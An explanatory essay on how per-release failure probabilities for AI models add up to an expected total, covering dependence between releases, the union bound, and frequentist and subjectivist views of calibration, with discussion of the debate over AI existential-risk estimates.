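# Adding up safety judgements: what per-release failure estimates say about total failures across many AI models

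## One hundred releases at 1% each: the arithmetic of the total

Before an AI company releases a new model, it has to judge whether the model is safe enough. It can't be certain, but it can express its doubt as a probability, such as a 1% chance that the model will fail. Suppose the company releases 100 models over time and estimates a 1% chance of failure for each. Should it expect one failure?

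The company should expect one failure only in the sense that one is the average of all the failure counts it thinks possible, weighted by their probabilities. One need not be the most likely count, or even a possible one. If the releases fail independently, the hundred estimates imply an almost two-in-three chance of at least one failure. If either all the releases fail or none do, the same estimates imply a 99% chance of no failures and a 1% chance of a hundred. A list of separate estimates doesn't show how the releases depend on one another.

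Developers' published rules seldom address combined risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that existing safety frameworks mostly accept or reject risks one at a time, and that criteria for adding them together are often absent or implicit. The paper discusses different kinds of risk in one model, but the same problem arises for a single kind of risk across a long series of models.

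### Terms

A *release* is an AI model, or a new version of one, that a developer puts into use after a safety judgement. A *failure* is the specific bad event that the judgement is about, such as the model causing a serious security breach within its first year. The arithmetic works for any event, as long as each release counts as at most one failure. The *per-release estimate* is the probability of failure that the judge (a person, a company or a regulator) states for a given release. The *expected total* is the sum of the per-release estimates.

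People who use such figures disagree about their meaning. A *frequentist* interprets a probability as a long-run relative frequency in a repeatable process, while a *subjectivist* interprets it as a person's degree of belief. Both accept the same axioms of probability, so the arithmetic of totals is the same under either view. That arithmetic requires the judge's probabilities to be *coherent*, meaning that they obey those axioms and that no set of bets at the judge's odds guarantees a loss.

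Releases are *independent* for a judge if learning how some turned out would not change the judge's estimates for the others. This is a strong condition, and calculating the expected total does not require it.

### Why the estimates add up

Take two releases at 1% each, and let b be the probability that both fail. Then the probability that only the first fails is 0.01 − b, and the same goes for the second alone. The average number of failures is therefore

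2 × b + 1 × (0.01 − b) + 1 × (0.01 − b) = 0.02.

The probability that both releases fail, b, cancels out of the sum. The expected total is 0.02 failures whether b is 0.0001, as for independent releases, or 0.01, as for two releases that always fail together.

The general proof works the same way. Lehman, Leighton and Meyer, in *Linearity of Expectation*, part of an MIT course text, assign each event a number that is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The average of that number is the event's probability. The count of events is the sum of these numbers, and the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, because regrouping the terms by event doesn't change the result. So the expected number of events is the sum of their probabilities, whether or not the events are independent. The estimates need not be equal either. Three releases with failure probabilities of 0.2%, 3% and 0.8%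 have an expected total of 0.04 failures.

Their illustration is a dinner party at which the guests' hats get mixed up and each man receives one at random. With 100 men, each has a 1% chance of getting his own hat back, just as each of the company's 100 releases has a 1% chance of failing. The expected number of men with the right hat is one, even though the events are not independent (if 99 men have their own hats, so does the last).

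AI evaluation uses the same calculation for single answers. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies a model's estimated probability of failure per answer by the number of queries it will receive to get the expected number of incidents. A model that fails once in 10,000 answers would be expected to fail 100 times in a million queries. The paper also finds that the comparison between models changes when the definition of failure is broadened to include, for example, gibberish. A sum over releases has the same weakness, because if the definition of failure changes halfway through the series, the total combines different kinds of events.

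The expected total is calculated from the judge's own probabilities, so it may differ from the actual number of failures. The example also assumes that the judge holds all hundred estimates at once, before learning any outcomes, because a judge who learned some outcomes along the way might have reason to revise the remaining estimates.

### Three judges who all say 1%

Everything else about the total depends on how the releases are related. For example, three judges could all give every one of the same 100 releases a 1% chance of failure.

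Judge A regards the releases as independent.

Judge B thinks that releases fail at some long-run rate, the *underlying rate*, but is unsure what it is. Shuffling the order of the releases would change none of her probabilities, so the releases are *exchangeable* for her, but they are not independent, because each failure would raise her estimate of the rate.

Judge C worries about a *common cause*, a single flaw, assumption or error that can make many releases fail, or many estimates wrong, together. For example, all 100 models might go through the same safety test, and that test might be unable to detect a certain kind of problem. He gives a 1% probability to a flaw that makes every release fail, and is certain that without it none will fail.

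| | Judge A: independent releases | Judge B: uncertain underlying rate | Judge C: one shared flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate for each release | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Expected total | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Standard deviation of the total | 0.99 | 1.40 | 9.95 |
| Chance of at least one failure | 63.4% | 50.3% | 1% |
| Chance of exactly one failure | 37.0% | 25.1% | 0% |
| Chance of five or more | 0.34% | 3.0% | 1% |

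For Judge A, the chance that all 100 releases avoid failure is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 36.6%, so the chance of at least one failure is 63.4%. The chance of exactly k failures is the number of ways to pick k releases out of 100, multiplied by 0.01ᵏ × 0.99¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ. The chances of zero to four failures add up to 99.66%, so the chance of five or more is 0.34%.

The table represents Judge B's uncertainty about the failure rate with a Beta(1,99) distribution, which is densest near zero and thins out quickly. Its average is 1%, but half the probability lies below 0.7%, about 13.5% lies above 2%, and about 0.6% lies above 5%. She thinks the rate is probably somewhat below 1% but might be much higher.

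There is a convenient way to picture this distribution. Draw 99 random numbers between 0 and 1, and let the smallest be the underlying rate. Then draw one more random number for each release, and count the release as a failure if its number falls below that rate. A single release fails when its number is the smallest of 100, which has a chance of 1 in 100, as it should. For the whole series there are 199 numbers, 100 of which belong to releases. At least one release fails when the smallest of all 199 belongs to a release, and the chance of that is 100/199, or 50.3%. Five or more fail when the five smallest all belong to releases:

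(100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) / (199 × 198 × 197 × 196 × 195) = 3.0%.

For Judge C, the total is 100 with probability 1% and zero otherwise, so the expected total is one. *Linearity of Expectation* (Meyer, 2013), a set of lecture slides, gives a similar example. A number of people sit around a revolving tray with one dish in front of each, and somebody spins it at random. Either everyone ends up with their original dish or nobody does, and the expected number who do is also one.

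For all three judges, the variance of the total is 0.99 × (1 + 99r), where r is the correlation between any two releases. It is 0 if releases are independent and 1 if they always fail or succeed together. The square root of the variance is the standard deviation, the usual measure of how far the total tends to stray from its average. The variance is 0.99 for Judge A, who has r = 0, and 99 for Judge C, who has r = 1. Judge B's r is only 1/101, but her variance is 1.96, nearly double Judge A's. A correlation of 0.01 would be very hard to detect in any one pair of releases, but 100 releases make 4,950 pairs, and the small effects add up. If Judge B learned that one release had failed, her estimate for any other would rise from 1% to about 2%. This much dependence makes her probability of five or more failures roughly nine times Judge A's.

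The expected total equals the chance of at least one failure multiplied by the average number of failures in the series that have any. That product is fixed at one, so when dependence raises the average, it makes at least one failure *less* likely. The average is 1.6 for Judge A, 2.0 for Judge B and 100 for Judge C. Judge C's estimates therefore give the highest chance of no failures, but also the highest chance of ten or more, at 1 in 100, compared with about 1 in 1,200 for Judge B and about 1 in 13 million for Judge A.

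*agent-risk* (2026), a paper on assessing the risk of changes to AI agents, reports an effect of this kind between agents rather than between releases. In its test, two agents worked in relay and shared state. Their policy violations tended to occur together, so treating the agents as independent overstated the chance of at least one violation by 6.6 percentage points. Without the shared state, the two agents' separate records were compatible with any probability of a double violation from 0 to 11.5%. Extra information about each task narrowed that range only to 4.1% to 11.5%.

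### The union bound

For any judge, the chance of at least one failure is at most the sum of the per-release estimates, whether or not the failures are independent. This is called the union bound, or Boole's inequality. It holds because the total number of failures is one or more whenever any release fails, so the average total, which equals the sum of the estimates, can't be smaller than the probability of at least one failure.

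The chance of at least one failure also cannot be lower than the largest single estimate. For 100 releases at 1% each, it must therefore lie between 1% and 100%. Judge C puts it at 1%. A fourth judge, who is sure that exactly one of the 100 models is bad but has no idea which, would put it at 100%. She would also estimate 1% for each release, but she would be the only one of the four who is certain that the total will be one.

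At 1% per release, the 100 estimates sum to 100%, so the bound is true but uninformative. It becomes informative when the sum is well below 100%. If each estimate were 0.01%, the chance of any failure would be at most 1%, whatever flaws the models might share. A regulator who wants to keep the chance of any failure in 100 releases under 5% can therefore ask for less than 0.05% on each, without knowing how the releases are related. The guarantee still depends on the estimates being right.

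*Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) applies such a budget to a related problem, in which a company tests several candidate updates and may release any that passes. A failure here means releasing an update that is worse than the current model by more than a set tolerance on some task, language or group of customers. In a simulation with 100 harmful candidates, testing each one separately at a 5% error level let a harmful update through in 97.5% of trials. Dividing the 5% among the candidates reduced this to 3.0%. The simulated candidates were independent, but the proof uses the union bound and so does not require independence.

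Safe updates can fail strict tests too. In the same paper's experiments on public digits data, the procedure kept the old model in every run because the tests lacked the statistical power to certify a new one.

### Expected total, likely range, actual total

"We expect one failure in 100 releases" is an ambiguous sentence, and a company that says it could be making any of three claims.

It could mean the expected total. That claim follows from adding up the estimates, so Judges A, B and C would all contradict themselves if they rejected it.

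The estimates give an expected total of one failure, but they don't imply that the total will probably be close to one. Judge A is 98% confident that the total will be between zero and three. Judge B needs a range of zero to four to be 97% confident. Judge C is 99% confident that there will be no failures, and assigns the remaining 1% to a total of 100.

Or it could be a forecast of the actual total, a whole number that can be counted once the outcome of every release is known. None of the three judges can make that forecast with any confidence. Even Judge A, for whom one is the most likely count, gives it only a 37% chance, and Judge C rules it out. Judge A gives a count of exactly five a 0.3% chance, Judge B gives it 1.6%, and Judge C considers it impossible, although all three agreed on the same hundred estimates.

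## What "a 1% chance of failure" means to a frequentist and to a subjectivist

Suppose a developer tests a new model and announces that it has a 1% chance of causing a serious failure, meaning a major security breach within a year of release. A year later, the breach either has or hasn't happened, and neither outcome proves the estimate wrong. Anyone adding up a hundred such estimates needs to know what evidence could count against one of them, and frequentists and subjectivists disagree about that.

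### A degree of belief

For a subjectivist, the 1% is the judge's degree of belief, defined by the bets she considers fair. At 1%, she thinks one cent is a fair price to buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if a failure occurs.

On the subjectivist view, a judge can give a probability to a flaw that is already in the finished model, even though nothing about the flaw is left to chance. Bruno de Finetti, the Italian statistician most closely associated with this view, wrote in a 1974 preface that it makes no difference whether we are uncertain about the future, the past, or something we could work out but haven't. *PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST (Part III)*, a post on a statistics blog, reproduces the passage.

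However, she can't choose each number independently of the others. Suppose she gives each of 100 releases a 1% chance of failure but expects three failures in total. She would sell a small ticket on each release for one cent, and she would pay $3 for a big ticket that pays $1 for every failure in the series. If someone buys all the small tickets from her and sells her the big one, she receives $1 and spends $3. She then collects $1 per failure on the big ticket and owes $1 per failure on the small ones, so the payouts cancel and she loses $2 however many releases fail.

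To avoid such losses she must expect one failure. More generally, if K of n releases fail and her estimates are p₁ to pₙ, coherence requires that

expected value of K/n = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ)/n.

De Finetti's frequency result is that the relative frequency a coherent judge expects equals the average of her stated probabilities, which is the sum from the hundred-release example divided by the number of releases. She can also use the result to go from a frequency to probabilities. If she is sure that exactly three of the 100 releases will fail, her estimates must sum to three, and if she can't tell the releases apart, each must be 3%. This is one way that knowing a frequency can shape her opinions, even though she doesn't think a probability *is* a frequency.

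De Finetti's representation theorem concerns exchangeable releases, whose order makes no difference to her. Imagine a long series of N such releases, and suppose for a moment that she knew how many would fail. Every way of placing the failures in the series would be equally likely for her, as if she were drawing balls without replacement from an urn with a known number of black ones. She doesn't know the number, so her actual opinion is a weighted average over many possible urns. As N grows, taking out a few balls hardly changes the mix, and the draws become practically independent. In the limit, her probability for any particular sequence of n releases with k failures is

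∫ θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dF(θ),

where θ is the underlying rate and F describes her uncertainty about it.

So a judge with exchangeable opinions must reason as if every release failed independently at one fixed rate that she doesn't know. Judges A, B and C in the hundred-release example differ only in F. Judge A puts all the weight on a rate of 1%, Judge B spreads it out, and Judge C puts 99% on a rate of zero and 1% on a rate of 100%. In *Calibration*, the philosopher van Fraassen (1983) treats the theorem as the model example of how subjectivists can match, within their own framework, what objectivists explain. The theorem lets subjectivists talk about an unknown rate without believing that one exists.

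The theorem applies only if the judge is willing to extend the series without end. The fourth judge in the hundred-release example is sure that exactly one model is bad. This judge's opinions are exchangeable, but no F reproduces them, because no mixture of fixed rates guarantees exactly one failure. The theorem also requires exchangeability, which is an opinion that a judge of AI models might well reject. If she thinks later models will be more capable and therefore more dangerous, the order of releases matters to her. She could still treat the releases within each generation as exchangeable, with a separate unknown rate for each generation.

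Neither of de Finetti's results guarantees that a judge's estimates will match what happens. If a judge gives each of 100 models a 1% chance of failure and 40 of them fail, she was badly wrong but not incoherent. A second judge who gave each model a 30% chance was equally coherent. Both judges can use the results to work out what they have to expect, given their other opinions, but a regulator can't use them to decide which judge to believe.

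### Counting similar releases

A single release has no long-run frequency, because the developer will release this model only once and it will either fail or not. To a frequentist, then, a 1% chance of failure has to describe something repeatable if it means anything.

The obvious frequentist reading of "a 1% chance of failure" is that 1% of similar releases fail. Van Fraassen explains that John Venn, the Victorian logician, broke this reasoning into two steps: the judge puts the case into a class, then estimates how often the event occurs in that class. Insurers do this when they price a driver's accident risk from the records of other drivers in the same city. An AI developer would need a list of comparable earlier releases, a single definition of failure for all of them, and a year of follow-up on each.

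A developer with no failures needs about 300 releases before it can reject, at the usual 5% level, a failure rate of 1% or more. If every release independently had a 1% chance of failing, the chance of 299 releases in a row without a failure would be 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%. At ten releases a year, reaching 300 takes 30 years.

The developer could get there sooner by including older models or those of other companies, but this raises the *reference class* problem. A reference class is the set of cases in which the frequency of failure is measured, and any model belongs to many such classes. Suppose that two of 400 earlier language models had led to a major breach, and that both were among the 40 able to write working attack software. A new model with that ability belongs to one class with a failure rate of 0.5% and another with a rate of 5%. The smaller class resembles the new model more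 closely, but its rate is based on only 40 cases. If the developer keeps narrowing the class by adding relevant details, it will eventually contain only the new model.

John Maynard Keynes raised this problem in his *Treatise on Probability*, and also asked where the frequency estimates come from and why numbers obtained this way should obey the probability axioms. Van Fraassen thinks the last question is the serious one, and gives an example from Toronto. When asked for the chance of precipitation, he consults an almanac and answers one in five. When asked for the chance of snow, he looks out at a cold, overcast December day and answers one in three. He has used a sensible class each time, but has made snow more likely than precipitation, which is impossible because snow is a form of precipitation. A developer could make the same mistake by estimating the chance of "any serious failure"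 from all its releases and the chance of "a serious security failure" from only the most capable ones.

### Treating the assessment as the repeatable procedure

A frequentist can instead apply the probability to the process that approved the model. Statisticians already interpret confidence intervals this way. A particular 95% confidence interval either contains the true value or doesn't, and the 95% describes the method, which produces intervals containing the true value in 95% of repeated uses. Similarly, "1%" could mean that 1% of the models that pass this company's assessment go on to fail.

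The analogy is imperfect because a valid 95% method has 95% coverage whatever the true value is, whereas the fraction of approved models that fail depends on which models the company submits for assessment as well as on the quality of the tests. Suppose the company assesses 1,000 candidate models, 100 of which would fail if released. Its tests catch 90% of those and never block a safe model. It then approves 910 models, of which 10 fail, a rate of 1.1%. If 400 of the 1,000 candidates were dangerous, the company would approve 640 models using the same tests, and 40 of them would fail, a rate of 6.3%, which is nearly six times as high.

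The miss rate, the share of dangerous models that get through, is 10% in both cases, and it is the closer counterpart to coverage. Zhang and colleagues' upgrade procedure gives this kind of guarantee, because its 5% limit on the chance of letting through any harmful update holds whatever share of the candidates is harmful.

The two rates also need different data. A company can estimate the miss rate without waiting for an accident by building models with known flaws and counting how many its tests catch, but it has to assume that real flaws are as easy to find as the planted ones. To estimate the failure rate among approved models, the rate that matters for the total, it must either follow the models after release or know how many dangerous candidates it tends to produce. The process also has to stay fixed, because a company that rewrites its tests for every new model has run each version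 only once.

This doesn't remove the reference class problem, because "models that passed our assessment" is also a reference class. But it is a less arbitrary one, since the company's own decisions define it and a regulator has to rely on it when letting the company judge its own models.

### Van Fraassen: could the numbers match the frequencies?

A regulator could also group releases by the chance of failure the judge gave them. The judge is *calibrated* if 1% of the releases given a 1% chance fail, 5% of those given a 5% chance fail, and so on. Van Fraassen used this idea to answer Keynes's last question without setting rules for choosing reference classes.

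Van Fraassen starts from two ways of evaluating a decision, such as going to see a play. You can ask whether it was reasonable given what you knew at the time, for example from the reviews, and whether it was vindicated by how good the play turned out to be. A decision is unreasonable if no possible outcome would vindicate it. Subjectivists apply this to bets, where vindication means not losing money, so a judge whose odds guarantee a loss is unreasonable. Van Fraassen keeps this argument, but for a frequentist he takes vindication to mean calibration.

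To show that calibration is the right goal, he proves a lemma. Suppose a forecaster sorts all the cases into classes that don't overlap, knows the frequency in each class, and announces that frequency as the probability for every case in it. Then the forecaster is perfectly calibrated. The cases called "1%" may come from several classes, but each of those classes has a frequency of 1%, so the pooled frequency is also 1%.

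A single forecast can hardly ever be calibrated in the ordinary sense. If a judge gives one release a 1% chance of failure, the observed frequency will be either 0% or 100%. Van Fraassen therefore asks whether the judge *could* be calibrated over a larger set, made up of the real release and imaginary ones about which the judge has exactly the same opinions. The judge is "frequency coherent" if the releases in such a set could turn out in a way that brings the frequencies as close as you like to the stated probabilities. Van Fraassen proves that a judge is frequency coherent if and only if the judge's probabilities obey the axioms of probability.

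An example shows one half of the proof. A judge gives a 1% probability to a security failure, 1% to a failure of any other kind, and 5% to a failure of either kind, while holding that no release can have both. In any such set of releases, real or imaginary, the frequencies of the two kinds must add up to the frequency of either. The judge's probabilities miss adding up by 3 percentage points, so at least one of the three must differ from its frequency by a point or more, however many releases there are. The other half concerns a judge who obeys the axioms. We can list every combination of outcomes and assign imaginary releases to each in proportion to its probability. With enough releases, the frequencies match the judge's probabilities as closely as we like.

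Van Fraassen's frequentist can choose a reference class freely for a few basic questions, without a rule for choosing it. The probability axioms then fix many of the other answers, a view he sums up as "rationality is only bridled irrationality". For example, a judge who gives "rain all day" 0.2 and "dry all day" 0.3 has to give "one or the other" 0.5.

This answers Keynes, but it is little use to a regulator. The matching frequencies may occur entirely among imaginary releases, so a developer who says 1% and one who says 30% both pass the test. Van Fraassen has used frequencies to arrive at coherence, which is what the subjectivist requires, and no one can work out from coherence alone how many real releases will fail.

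### Seidenfeld: what a calibration record is worth

Actual calibration is a stricter test than possible calibration, but the philosopher Seidenfeld (1985), in *Calibration, Coherence, and Scoring Rules*, raised three objections to using it to decide which judge is more reliable.

He argued that surveys of calibration are useless unless they account for how the questions are connected. This matters a great deal for AI releases. If 100 models share a flaw that the company's tests can't detect, their outcomes are closer to one observation than to 100. A judge who gave each model a 1% chance of being safe, or a 99% chance, would look very good or very bad depending only on whether that flaw caused failures.

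Seidenfeld objects that long-run calibration doesn't favour one coherent judge over another. Dawid had proved in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* that a coherent forecaster expects to be well calibrated. Seidenfeld points out that a coherent judge who learns the outcomes along the way is almost sure of being calibrated eventually, and so is every coherent judge who disagrees. An outsider with a long record can still see who did badly, but no judge can defend their numbers today by saying they expect to be calibrated.

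In the short run, a judge can look better calibrated by hiding what she knows. Suppose she thinks that 10 of 100 releases each have an independent 10% chance of failure and that the other 90 are certain to be safe. She expects one failure. If she reports what she thinks, the failure rate among the ten risky models will typically miss 10% by about 9.5 percentage points (the standard deviation), because ten is a small sample. If she instead reports 1% for all 100, the overall rate will typically miss by less than one point. If she is scored by the largest gap between a stated probability and the observed frequency, she will therefore look like a better judge for concealing which ten models are risky. Both reports give the same expected number of failures, so comparing that number with the actual total wouldn't reveal what she hid.

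A judge can also improve a calibration record by padding it with easy questions. Van Fraassen imagines someone who assigns a probability of 1/6 to rain and 1/6 to *no* rain, then answers 1/6 to a thousand questions about whether a fair die will land on a particular face. The 1,002 answers will probably be well calibrated overall, although the two about rain are absurd. Similarly, a company's thousands of routine predictions could make its overall record look good even if its estimates of serious failures were bad.

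Researchers have since defined calibration in many different ways. *Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships* (Derr, Finocchiaro and Williamson, 2025) describes the field as a jungle with no single right definition. It discusses a system that predicts whether Wisconsin pupils will graduate from high school on time. The system isn't calibrated in the usual sense, because the graduation rate among pupils with a given score doesn't match that score, but the pupils it labels "high risk" do graduate less often than the rest. Similarly, a developer could correctly sort its models into riskier and safer ones but give them failure probabilities that add up to the wrong total.

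A developer can also predict the total correctly when its estimates for individual models are wrong. Derr and colleagues mention a looser notion of calibration, which requires only that the average prediction over a group equal the average outcome. A correct total requires no more than that. If a developer gives 50 releases a 2% chance of failure each and another 50 a 0% chance, it predicts one failure in total. If one model then fails, and it is one of those given 0%, the total is exactly right even though the developer was wrong about which models could fail.

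### The dispute over AI risk estimates

The same disagreement appears in the debate about AI and human extinction. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments shouldn't base policy on estimates of this risk. They say a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by counting past cases, reasoning from a reliable theory, or pointing to good personal judgement, and that none of these works for extinction by AI.

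Past frequencies can't give us the probability that people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, because there is no suitable reference class. Forecasters have tried the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths, but Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these is evidence about either event. They accept that the problem is one of degree, since no event has a single correct reference class. Physicists can use theory to extrapolate from thousands of small asteroid impacts to the frequency of large ones, but nobody has a comparable model of technological progress and governance.

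That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. Participants in a 2022 forecasting tournament on existential risks spent months trying to persuade one another. Afterwards, the median AI expert gave extinction by AI before 2100 a probability of 3%, and the median superforecaster (a forecaster with a strong record on other questions) gave 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave a figure too close to zero to read off the chart.

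Narayanan and Kapoor argue that track records would not settle who is right either. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who gives the same forecasts except that she never goes below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, showing reliably that the first is better takes on the order of a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and a trillion under another.

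That argument is strong for extinction but much weaker for a series of releases. The forecasters in it need so many cases because only about one event in a hundred has a probability below 1%, and their scores barely differ even on those. If a judge gives every release a 1% chance of failure and the true rate is one in a million, about 300 releases will very probably pass without a failure. That record would already count against his estimate if he had called the releases independent, but not if he had attributed the whole 1% to one possible flaw shared by all of them, because then he would have expected no failures.

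One reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that institutions already act on subjective numbers. A single company has no bankruptcy rate of its own, yet investors' guesses about whether it will go bankrupt affect its share price, which people use to make decisions. Doctors also have to go beyond the average patient when they give a prognosis. These examples support the developer's 1% better than they support a probability of extinction. Many companies go bankrupt each year, so an investor who keeps misjudging the risk will lose money. Unlike extinction, security breaches could provide similar feedback.

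The writer Scott Alexander has defended giving probabilities to unique events in general. Narayanan and Kapoor cite his defence and largely agree with it, so they don't hold the strict frequentist position that a one-off event has no probability. Their complaint is about the evidence behind a forecast and who is affected by decisions based on it. A government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation, which a number alone can't provide. They don't object to companies using forecasts for their own decisions. By that standard, a developer may privately rely on its 1% estimate, but a regulator who bases rules on it needs to see the reasons behind it.

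### Lohn: separating evidence from ignorance

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, suggests asking for more than a probability. Suppose you have seen only three sides of a six-sided die, and one has a star while two are blank. One in three is a reasonable estimate of the chance of rolling a star, since a third of the sides you have seen have one. But you have seen a star on only one of the six sides, and as many as four could have one.

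Lohn calls the one in six *Belief*, the strength of the evidence for an outcome, and the four in six *Plausibility*, which is what remains after subtracting the evidence against it from one. The gap between them is ignorance. He records an expert's view as three numbers that sum to one: certainty that the event will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. To get a probability, he divides the first number by the sum of the first two, which assumes that the unseen sides are like the visible ones.

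Two developers who both say "1%" can then mean very different things. One has tested its model exhaustively and has the triplet (0.01, 0.99, 0), so Belief and Plausibility are both 1%. The other has barely started testing and has the triplet (0.0001, 0.0099, 0.99), which also gives a probability of 1%, but with a Belief of 0.01% and a Plausibility of 99.01%. Lohn recommends that policymakers keep asking for the probability, and also ask how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

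In one study, a group of AI sceptics put the probability of an existential catastrophe at 0.1%, and a group of worried forecasters put it at 25%. Lohn shows that both groups could have had the same Belief, 0.05%, and differed only in how much evidence they saw against a catastrophe and how much they thought they didn't know. We don't know whether this explains their disagreement, because nobody asked them.

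A subjectivist could reply that probability theory can already express ignorance, since a judge who knows little can spread F over a wide range of underlying rates. Lohn answers that she must then choose a particular shape for the distribution, and can rarely justify the choice. His own method has a similar weakness when it combines experts. If two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe and ignorant about everything else, their combined Belief is 32% and their combined Plausibility is 100%. If they instead assign all their remaining certainty to there being no catastrophe, one standard rule gives 4.2% for both figures, while another, which counts disagreement as ignorance, gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. Lohn admits that this is an important shortcoming, and that experts may be worse at judging Belief and Plausibility than at judging probabilities, which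 they have practised more.

For a series of releases, his figures give a range for the expected number of failures. Belief and Plausibility can serve as lower and upper limits on a probability for a single judge with a simple triplet, though they can't always do so, especially when the evidence comes from conflicting experts. If the thorough developer released 100 models, each with the triplet above, its expected total would be one failure. The careless developer's expected total would be anywhere between 0.01 and 99.

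## A judge who never learns the outcomes

A judge might give every model in a long series a 1% chance of failure and then hear nothing more about any of them. Dawid imagines a weather forecaster in this position, who writes out his rain forecasts for the whole coming year on 31 December and then retires. Judges of AI models sometimes have to work like this. If a company releases a model every month and counts any serious breach in the first year as a failure, it has to judge about a dozen more models before the first one's year is up. Some failures, such as a data theft that leaves no trace, may never come to light.

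A judge who never learns the outcomes hears nothing whether or not a breach occurs, so silence gives her no reason to change her failure estimates. If she would have heard about a breach, each month without a report would be evidence that the models are safe, and she should lower her estimates.

### Why she can't count on being calibrated

*A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) reviews what probability theory implies for a judge who never learns the outcomes. If she is coherent and regards the releases as exchangeable, she expects to be well calibrated if and only if she also regards them as independent. Expecting to be well calibrated means being practically certain that, over a long enough series, the fraction of releases that fail will match her estimate.

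The proof uses de Finetti's representation theorem, which lets us treat her as someone who thinks the releases fail independently at a fixed rate that she may not know.

1. She gives every release the same estimate, m, because their order makes no difference to her. This is the average of the underlying rates she thinks possible, weighted by their probabilities. Since she learns nothing along the way, she still says m for the last release.
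2. Call the actual underlying rate θ. By the law of large numbers, the fraction of releases that fail gets closer and closer to θ as the series grows.
3. Her estimates therefore match the long-run frequency only if θ equals m.
4. She can be certain of that only if she has no doubt about the rate. But then no outcome could change her estimate for another release, so the releases are independent for her.

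Conversely, if she treats the releases as independent and gives each one a probability m of failure, she is certain, by the law of large numbers, that the frequency of failures will approach m.

Judge B from the hundred-release example described her doubt about the underlying rate with a Beta(1,99) distribution, which we pictured as the smallest of 99 random numbers between 0 and 1. The smallest number exceeds x only if all 99 do, so her probability that the rate is above x is (1 − x)⁹⁹. This equals 95% when x is about 0.05%, and 5% when x is about 3.0%. Those two values bound her 90% range for the underlying rate, even though she estimates 1% for every release. In 10,000 releases, that range corresponds to roughly 5 to 300 failures.

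Judge A, who regards the releases as independent, also expects 100 failures in 10,000 releases, but his 90% range is only about 84 to 117. Over 100 releases the two judges' ranges were nearly the same. As the number of releases grows, chance variation averages out, so Judge A becomes surer of the failure frequency. Judge B's doubt about the rate doesn't average out, because the same unknown rate applies to every release. She puts the chance of a total between 80 and 120 at only 15%, while he puts it at 96%.

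Judge C thinks that either every release will fail or none will, so he can even be certain that he *won't* be calibrated. He gives each release a 1% chance of failing, but he knows that the actual failure rate will be 0% or 100%.

The expected total is still 100 failures for all three. Judge B can consistently give each release a 1% chance of failing and doubt that 1% of releases will fail. Given that she can't find out more, 1% of the payout is a fair price for a bet that any one release will fail.

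Kadane and Lichtenstein considered what the theorem meant for psychology. Many experiments had found people to be overconfident, but none had tested whether the participants regarded the questions as independent. Without feedback, a participant who did not regard them as independent could be coherent and still have no reason to expect good calibration. Kadane and Lichtenstein speculated that the overconfidence findings were still valid, but they thought that efforts to train people to be calibrated might be misplaced.

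A company could use the same argument to excuse a bad record. If it estimates a 1% chance of failure for each of 10,000 releases and 300 fail, it could claim to have been in Judge B's position, where 300 failures is high but not astonishing, rather than Judge A's, where it is practically impossible. Both judges gave the same 10,000 estimates, so a regulator can hold the company to one position or the other only if the company also said, before the outcomes were known, how sure it was of the rate.

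### The judge as a common cause

Judge A's assumption that failures are independent might seem reasonable when the releases have little in common. For example, a judge might assess one company's customer-service chatbot and another company's model for steering warehouse robots, which share no code, training data or safety tests.

Harrison (1977), in *Independence and Calibration in Decision Analysis*, called a person "potentially miscalibrated" if she has any doubt that her future probabilities will agree with the observed frequencies. He argued that such a person will never regard any two events as independent.

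Suppose the judge thinks it equally likely that 0.5% or 1.5% of the models she calls "1%" will fail. She then learns that the chatbot failed, which was three times as likely at the higher rate. She now gives the higher rate a probability of 75%, so her estimate for the warehouse model rises to 0.25 × 0.5% + 0.75 × 1.5% = 1.25%. Her estimate rises because the chatbot's failure is evidence that her 1% judgements are too low, even though it is not evidence about warehouse robots themselves.

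In general, her probability that both models fail is the average of θ² over her belief about θ. This exceeds m² by the variance of that belief, so the gap is larger when she is more uncertain about θ and zero only when she is certain.

Harrison's conclusion does not hold for every kind of doubt. A judge might think she is unreliable about both chatbots and robots, but for unrelated reasons. Learning that she misjudged one would then not affect her estimate for the other. The conclusion holds only if she suspects a fault that could affect both estimates, such as a general tendency to trust whatever developers tell her. It is hard to see how a team that uses one method to assess a series of similar models could rule out every fault of this kind.

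Harrison didn't think this kind of doubt prevents people from making rational decisions, but he warned that it may make the theory much harder to turn into practical procedures. If 100 releases are independent, their 100 separate estimates determine the probability of every combination of failures and successes. In general, the judge needs a probability for each of the 2¹⁰⁰ combinations. If the releases are exchangeable, the judge needs probabilities only for the 101 possible totals, from zero to 100 failures.

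Dawid, discussing Harrison's argument, gives an example of what can happen to someone who ignores it. A forecaster states his medians for many apparently unrelated quantities, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, the freezing point of mercury and the population of the USSR. Each median is the value he thinks the true figure is equally likely to be above or below. He then learns that 80% of the true figures are above his medians.

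If he regarded the quantities as independent, this is like tossing a fair coin many times and getting 80% heads. Eight or more heads in ten tosses is unremarkable, with a probability of 5.5%, but 80 or more in 100 tosses has a probability of about one in 1.8 billion. Blaming bad luck would be absurd, so he has to reject the assumptions behind his calculation. According to Dawid, Harrison's moral is that the quantities were related all along, simply because the same person assessed them.

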